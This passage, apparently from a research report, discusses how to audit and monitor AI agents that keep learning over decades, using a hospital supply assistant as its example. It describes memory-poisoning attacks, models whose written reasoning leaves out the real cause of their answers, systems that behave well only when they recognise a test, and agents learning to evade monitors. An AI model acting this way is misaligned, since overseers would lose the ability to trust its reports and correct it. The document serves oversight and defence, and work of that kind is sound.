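| Patient records | 6.4% | 67% | 53% | 31% |
| Driving | 10.6% | 73% | 56% | 46% |
| Mixed attacks | 4.1% | 55% | 40% | 19% |

Claude Opus 5 received worked examples and the same information, so training on the results of reruns clearly helped. But most alerts are still false, and that share would rise where harmful notes are rarer. If one retrieved note in 1,000 were harmful, about one in 180 alerts would be correct for a detector as accurate as DriftGuard was on the mixed attacks.

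DriftGuard did better as a defence. In separate tests with three kinds of attack, 20% to 77% of attacks succeeded without protection, and 3% to 6% succeeded with DriftGuard. When a language model read and judged the memories instead, with the same method of rewriting, 9% to 20% succeeded. Many false alarms are acceptable in a defence if rewriting a harmless note does little damage, but an auditor who has to explain an order can't treat every alert as a cause.

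The evidence doesn't cover slow change without an attacker. All the test sets contain planted attacks, and the rewriting step looks for a suspected harmful instruction. An ordinary note saying that the ward manager dislikes delays has no such instruction to remove. DriftGuard also changes only one memory at a time. If either of two notes is enough to produce an action, changing one leaves the action the same, so both can look harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that DriftGuard doesn't capture interactions between memories and may not stay reliable in new settings. Over twenty years, the hospital would have to keep retraining the detector, whose own predictions could drift between updates.

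### Experience stored in the weights

If the assistant learned by changing its weights, there would be no note to remove. The direct equivalent of the removal test would be to retrain the model without a particular experience, which is usually far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. Call that direction *g*, and let *h* be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the output under investigation more likely. If the model was trained on *m* examples, removing one of them changes the output's loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds it, by approximately

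(1/*m*) × *h*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*.

A positive influence score means that the training example made the output more likely. The matrix *H* describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the smaller models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the output, while in the largest they were more often related to it in theme.

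A calculation of that size can still give wrong answers. Chang and colleagues, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), searched all 160 billion tokens used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They checked their results by training the model a little more on each passage and measuring how its prediction changed. Their influence method found passages that changed the prediction more than those found by ordinary keyword search, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. In the hospital, a search may therefore find text that describes a bad habit but didn't cause it.

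The most accurate results come from smaller tests. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, predicts almost exactly how a model's behaviour would change if it were retrained without chosen examples, whereas earlier methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the actual results. Its language-model tests involved fine-tuning models of about two billion parameters or fewer. The method calculates backwards through the original training run, so to use it on a system that had trained itself daily for twenty years, the hospital would have to be able to reproduce all twenty years of training.

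Influence functions in their usual form also assume that training has settled and that the order of examples doesn't matter. Neither is true of a system that never stops learning. And because they estimate the effect of removing one example, they miss influence shared by many similar examples, as removal scores do. If 5,000 approved orders each taught the assistant that "urgent" gets quick approval, removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

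### Comparing versions of the system

An auditor who can't identify the experience may still be able to find out when the behaviour changed. Suppose the hospital has 240 monthly snapshots, and the assistant consulted the pharmacist in the first but not in the last. The auditor tests the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. If the behaviour changed once and stayed changed, eight tests are enough to find the month. The auditor can then search that month's notes, training data and software updates. This method can't trace the change to a single month if the assistant stopped consulting the pharmacist gradually over nine years.

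Researchers can also compare the internal activity of two versions of a model. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), gave random text to models from before and after training on a narrow subject. When they added the average difference in activity back into the model, it produced text resembling the training material. This worked on models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, but mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. A hospital assistant's experience would be similarly mixed, so its traces would probably be faint.

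*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) compared versions of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. After narrow training on bad advice or faulty code, an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active, and changing its strength changed how badly the model behaved. This is good causal evidence about the mechanism, but the researchers already knew what they had trained the model on, which is what an auditor would be trying to find out.

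### Asking the system why it acted

Asking the assistant to explain a decision would take much less work than tracing it, but a plausible explanation can leave out the main cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested such explanations by slipping a hint into a question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models may do better.

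Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned from human texts how to explain addition, separately from learning how to add.

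Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their aims on tasks too hard to do without writing out the steps. The assistant's written reasoning about a complicated shortage might therefore be informative. Skipping a sign-off takes no calculation, so the assistant could do it without writing down why.

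Saving the explanation in 2033 doesn't make it more accurate. If the assistant writes "Skipped sign-off because ward 6 has standing permission", that sentence becomes another memory. It may be wrong about the cause, and later sessions may treat it as evidence that the permission exists. Claudius's notes about a meeting that never happened show how convincing such a record can look. The auditor can test a stored explanation by removing the permission it cites and rerunning the order. If the assistant still skips sign-off, something other than that permission was enough to cause the skip.

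### Whether readable notes keep a system auditable

People often argue for keeping an agent's learning in text because they can read it. They can search for "ward 6", correct a wrong statement and delete a permission, none of which anyone can do reliably with weights. But they can easily overestimate how much reading a note reveals about its effects.

Dabas and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.3 70B to find out why private preferences changed an agent's professional choices in the tool-drift experiments. They first recorded how the model's internal activity changed when they explicitly told it to be, for example, impatient. Harmless memories about an impatient user pushed the activity in the same direction. Pushing it the opposite way restored the correct value in 49 of the 66 cases where memories had changed a setting. A note that reads as a fact about someone's reading habits can therefore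 act like an instruction. This internal evidence comes from one model and from the same worst-case scenarios.

Judging a memory's relevance from its text is also unreliable. In 50 harder cases, a filter that did this discarded 39% of the relevant memories and kept 10% of the irrelevant ones. Similarly, DriftGuard's score for ranking harmful memories on the driving tests fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when it had only the memory and the request, without the history of the task.

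Training a model on text can pass on even less visible influences. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the preference. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. This happened when both models started from the same or closely matched weights, but not when a model read the numbers without being trained on them. If the hospital's vendor used twenty years of notes to train the next assistant, inspecting the notes first might not reveal everything the assistant would learn from them.

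The stronger argument for storing experience as text is that auditors can experiment on it. An auditor who read "The manager of ward 6 hates waiting" would have no reason to suspect that it affects sign-off. But they can delete that sentence, leave everything else unchanged, and run the order another hundred times to see whether sign-off changes. Nobody can yet do this with a single experience that years of training have spread across the weights.

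## Testing the same system again and again over the years

An auditor traces an order to its causes only after somebody suspects a problem. If the assistant consults the pharmacist a little less each year, the hospital may suspect nothing until a patient is harmed. Repeated testing could reveal the change earlier. The hospital would give the assistant the same questions and tasks, known as probes, at intervals and compare the results.

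### One test cycle

Suppose the hospital checks every January whether the assistant still asks a pharmacist before it substitutes one drug for another.

1. Engineers copy the complete system, including the weights, notes, instructions, tools and software.
2. They stop the copy from learning by blocking changes to its notes and weights. They also connect it to simulated versions of the ordering system and e-mail.
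3. They run a fixed set of probes, such as a request for a blood thinner that is out of stock. Every trial starts from the same saved state, so one probe can't influence the next.
4. They score the results by a written rule and compare the failure rate with that of the first snapshot, from 2026, and that of the latest one.
5. They save the replies and scores and discard the copy.

The comparison with 2026 is most reliable if the first snapshot still runs, because engineers can then test both versions in the same week with the same scoring. If it no longer runs, they have to rely on the replies saved in 2026. They can also test the current model with an empty store, as in the experiments on conduct, to see whether the notes caused a change.

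Ideally, engineers would test the system after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns often and separately for each user. Some tests should be long, because some faults appear only after the system has been working for an hour.

### Why the live system shouldn't remember its tests

If the hospital tested the live assistant instead of a copy, the assistant might write the correct answers into its notes. It would then do well on the probes in later years even if it had become careless with real orders.

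The tests could also change how the assistant works. If a test involved an imaginary supplier with a large stock of blood thinners, the assistant might record the supplier as real and try to order from it during the next shortage. It could also learn to tell tests from ordinary work, and behave well only in tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system may act strategically once it recognises an evaluation.

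Information about the test can still reach the assistant after the copy is discarded. The assistant might read an e-mail in which two managers discuss the results, or the vendor might train the next model on logs that contain the probes. The scores need as much protection as the questions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent that learns from a monitor's scores is effectively training to get past the monitor.

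### How many trials a small change requires

Suppose the assistant skipped the pharmacist in 2% of trials in 2026, and the hospital wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. With 100 trials at each date, it would expect two failures and then three, which is well within chance. The number of trials needed at each date is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

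Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ (the power) at 80%. The formula gives about 3,800 trials for rates of 2% and 3%, and about 39,000 for 0.2% and 0.3%.

At 30 seconds a trial, 3,800 trials take about 32 hours on one machine. That is practical once a year, but a hospital that tested after every nightly update would need more than one machine to check this one behaviour.

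The formula also assumes independent trials. If the hospital ran 38 probes a hundred times each, it would measure the assistant's behaviour on those 38 requests precisely but learn much less about drug substitutions in general. It would do better to write thousands of different probes, perhaps by varying the drug, the ward and the urgency.

Repeating the test over many years also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the hospital could apply a stricter threshold to each test, but it would then need about 7,300 trials at each date instead of 3,800.

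### Slow drift and the choice of baseline

Now suppose the true failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, doubling from 2% to 4% by 2046. The table shows the chance that a test with 3,800 trials at each date would find a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Year | True failure rate | Compared with the year before | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2.5% | 6% | 31% |
| 2036 | 3.0% | 6% | 80% |
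| 2041 | 3.5% | 6% | 98% |
| 2046 | 4.0% | 6% | Over 99% |

The yearly comparison is almost useless against drift this slow. About one of the twenty yearly tests would raise an alarm, and the hospital could reasonably dismiss it as chance, because a system that hadn't changed at all would fail 5% of the time.

The same problem can occur when a regulator or manufacturer approves a series of updates. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They consider a rule that accepts an update if no performance measure falls by more than five percentage points and at least one improves.

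A program that finds blocked arteries in brain scans might start by detecting 87% of blockages and correctly clearing 89% of the other scans, the figures Feng and colleagues give for a real product called ContaCT. If each update worsens one figure by 2.5 percentage points and improves the other by 1.25, alternating which one worsens, every update satisfies the rule when compared with the version before it. After twenty updates, however, the program detects 74.5% of blockages and correctly clears 76.5% of the other scans. In simulations with this pattern, performance consistently declined gradually under a policy of comparing each update only with the last approved version.

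Comparing only with the original system doesn't solve the problem either. If the assistant's failure rate fell from 2% in 2026 to 0.5% five years later, it could then quadruple without exceeding the original rate. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the program improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. The policy that used only the original as its baseline performed about as badly as approving everything.

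Feng and colleagues' own policies compare each update with every version approved so far, which controlled the decline without blocking many good updates. But each extra comparison adds a chance of error, so one of the policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, set to 15 time points in the simulations. If the limit applied to an endless series of updates, the policy would gradually use up its allowance for error and approve very little. With yearly updates, a window of 15 time points would span 15 years, so the limit wouldn't cover the hospital's full twenty.

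The guarantees also assume that patients and data stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier protection against bio-creep fails when they don't. The hospital's probes partly avoid this problem because they stay fixed while the patients change, but by 2046 the probes may no longer resemble the assistant's work.

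### How the yardstick ages

A fixed set of probes can give different results over time even if the assistant doesn't change. If a language model grades the replies and the vendor replaces that grader with a stricter one in 2034, the failure rate will seem to jump. The hospital can check for this by having the new grader score the replies saved in 2033, which is another reason to keep the replies themselves.

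Tests also leak. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions to match a widely used mathematics test whose questions had long been public. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new questions, although many of the best showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. To guard against leaks, the hospital could write a large pool of probes in 2026, divide it randomly into twenty sets, and open one set a year. The sets would be about equally difficult, and a leak of the 2030 set wouldn't affect the 2031 set.

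Faulty questions can also mislead an auditor. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contain an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. If the answer key is wrong, a model that learns the right answer loses a mark, so an auditor who relied on the virology score could mistake an improvement for drift.

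A test also stops being informative when the system passes everything. If the assistant has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, so it could get several times worse before the test showed any change. Harder tests help, but they have no 2026 results to compare against. The usual remedy is to run the old and new tests side by side for at least one year. Each changeover adds some uncertainty to the comparison with 2026.

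New duties have the same effect. If the assistant takes over managing the blood stock in 2035, the earliest possible baseline for that work is from 2035. The hospital should keep running the old probes for as long as the old duties continue, and report the results for old and new duties separately, because an average could hide a decline in one of them.

### Simulated histories before release

Yearly testing detects drift only after it has happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trying to anticipate drift by evaluating a system's trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change as it gains experience. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories. At regular intervals they would pause learning, test the copies, and then let the histories continue.

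The simulated experience could come from three sources. Evaluators could write it themselves and include attempts to corrupt the system. Simulated users could react to what the system does. For example, a ward manager could start to complain after receiving late deliveries. The system could also choose some of its own tasks.

The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often each occurs. If none of 200 simulated hospitals produced an assistant that skipped the pharmacist, this would probably happen in fewer than 1.5% of hospitals of that kind. The result would be weak evidence about hospitals unlike the simulated ones.

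Evaluators would also use the histories to train a monitor, a separate model that forecasts how a system will change. Each training example would combine the system's state at one point, the interactions that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. Once the assistant was in service, the monitor could estimate, say, a 10% chance that it would stop consulting the pharmacist within six months. For such forecasts to be useful, about one in ten of the events rated at 10% should happen. The paper argues for these tools but reports no results from building them for agents with long-term memory.

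Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles, both from the mathematics of systems that change over time. One is sensitivity to small differences, as in the weather, where tiny errors in today's measurements eventually ruin the forecast. If a difference starts at size *δ*₀ and grows at a constant rate *λ*, its size after *t* sessions is

*δ*ₜ = *δ*₀ e^(*λt*).

Suppose the difference between two assistants doubles every 30 sessions. A difference of one part in a million would reach full size after 20 doublings, or 600 sessions, which is less than two years at one session a day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 300 sessions.

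The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends to keep. An assistant that usually asks the pharmacist fills its notes with examples of asking and copies them, while one that skipped the pharmacist during an early crisis does the same with examples of skipping. If every simulated hospital had a calm first year, evaluators would see only the habit of asking, however many hospitals they simulated.

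A single example can prove that either obstacle exists, but ruling it out would require knowing every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both obstacles plausible for learning AI systems and say experiments are needed to determine how severe they are. Sensitivity might also matter less than the equation suggests. For example, two assistants could have completely different notes about suppliers and still consult the pharmacist equally often.

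### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest choosing learning methods that avoid these obstacles. Under a contractive update rule, differences between two copies shrink with each update. If they shrink by 1% a session, about 1% of the original difference remains after 460 sessions. This makes the system more predictable, but the effects of old experience fade too. A strongly contractive hospital assistant would lose useful lessons from 2029 along with the bad habits.

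The goals built into a system also affect its long-term behaviour. A system that seeks out new experience visits states that others never reach, but becomes more sensitive to small differences. One that tries to avoid surprises is steadier but may get stuck in an attractor.

The other two suggestions are closer to ordinary management. Developers could stop a system from accumulating more experience than a monitor can reliably forecast, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when forecasts become unreliable. A hospital could apply both to a memory store today, for example by freezing the notes until the assistant passes its next test. Until then, the assistant would miss any supplier changes unless a person entered them.

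### Histories that no test can fake

Alex Mallen objects in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that a simulated history may lack what makes a real one risky. Evaluators might be able to build an artificial memory store as large as the real one, but they can't reproduce the long chain of causes behind it. After twenty years, the hospital's notes would be the ones that survived thousands of rounds of use, rewriting and deletion. A model could write 73,000 convincing notes in a few days, but they wouldn't have gone through that selection.

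This matters more when selection is stronger. One reply to *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than selection during training, so if training didn't produce a desire for power, use probably won't either. It acknowledges that this is less convincing if developers worked hard to suppress such motives in training but did nothing about them afterwards. The argument is about power-seeking, so it offers little reassurance about an assistant that becomes careless.

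Testing a copy of the live system avoids the objection that the test lacks the system's real history. Mallen recommends repeating alignment audits while a system is in use, but notes that they take substantial resources and that the audit team may already be busy with the next model.

Developers' published risk assessments focus mostly on the system at release. In 2026, Redwood Research reviewed several to see whether they addressed one kind of later change, the spread of misaligned goals between copies of a model during use. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos did, but the documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Anthropic's analysis relied partly on Mythos being poor at carrying out long-term plans unnoticed, and Anthropic's overall risk assessment didn't refer back to that analysis. The review covers documents available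 by May 2026 and doesn't assess whether they address more ordinary drift.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Medical regulators have already had to decide which changes to a learning system need a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it first applies to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

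For the brain-scan program, the plan might allow retraining on new scans if the program still detects at least 87% of blockages. At a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff explained that manufacturers then have to check whether the plan lists each change and whether they followed its methods and met its performance targets. If both are true, they document the change and need no new submission. Otherwise, they have to work out whether the change requires one, which it usually does. The August 2025 version of the guidance also includes a decision flowchart (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

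The FDA's approach offers some protection against bio-creep. The plan must show that the changed device will remain as safe and effective as the version without the changes. Another manufacturer seeking clearance by comparison with that device must use the version from before any changes under the plan. But Feng and colleagues' second simulation shows that a fixed baseline doesn't stop a device from losing later improvements.

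Innolitics' *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) reproduces the December 2024 version, which explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device when that version came out. Predetermined change control plans suit a program with one task and a few measures of success, but nobody could list in advance everything a supply assistant might write in its notes over twenty years. An assistant that only orders supplies probably wouldn't count as a medical device anyway.

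The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that goes on learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify how many notes or how large a change would turn ordinary learning into a substantial modification, so a provider would have to define the limits in its documentation and test whether the system stays within them. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become its future inputs.

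### After a failed test

Suppose the assistant skips the pharmacist in 4% of trials in the 2046 test, and the hospital decides this is too often. The hospital can repair the assistant, roll it back to an earlier snapshot or replace it with a new system.

A repair might delete a misleading note, restore a rule to the standing instructions or retrain the weights. It keeps nearly everything the assistant has learned, but the habit may persist because of other notes. Repairs also use up some of the probes, because engineers have to confirm each repair with probes they didn't use to make it.

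Rolling back to 2036 would return the assistant to a version that skipped the pharmacist in about 3% of trials, and it would lose ten years of useful knowledge. The assistant would try to order from suppliers that had closed and might not know about deliveries on their way. The hospital could copy selected facts from the later notes, such as current suppliers and open orders, but it might copy the cause of the problem too. If the habit came from the hospital's routine, such as managers praising quick orders, the restored assistant would probably learn it again.

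A new system could start without the old notes, but the hospital would then lose two decades of experience with its wards and suppliers. Letting it read the notes would recover much of that experience but could also pass on the habit, as happened when some models took over a portfolio that another model had steered off course. The hospital could instead keep the old notes in an archive that only staff can search. The new system would also need its own first test.

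Before repairing or replacing the assistant that failed, the hospital should save a complete copy of it. Otherwise it would lose the best way to find out why the assistant failed.
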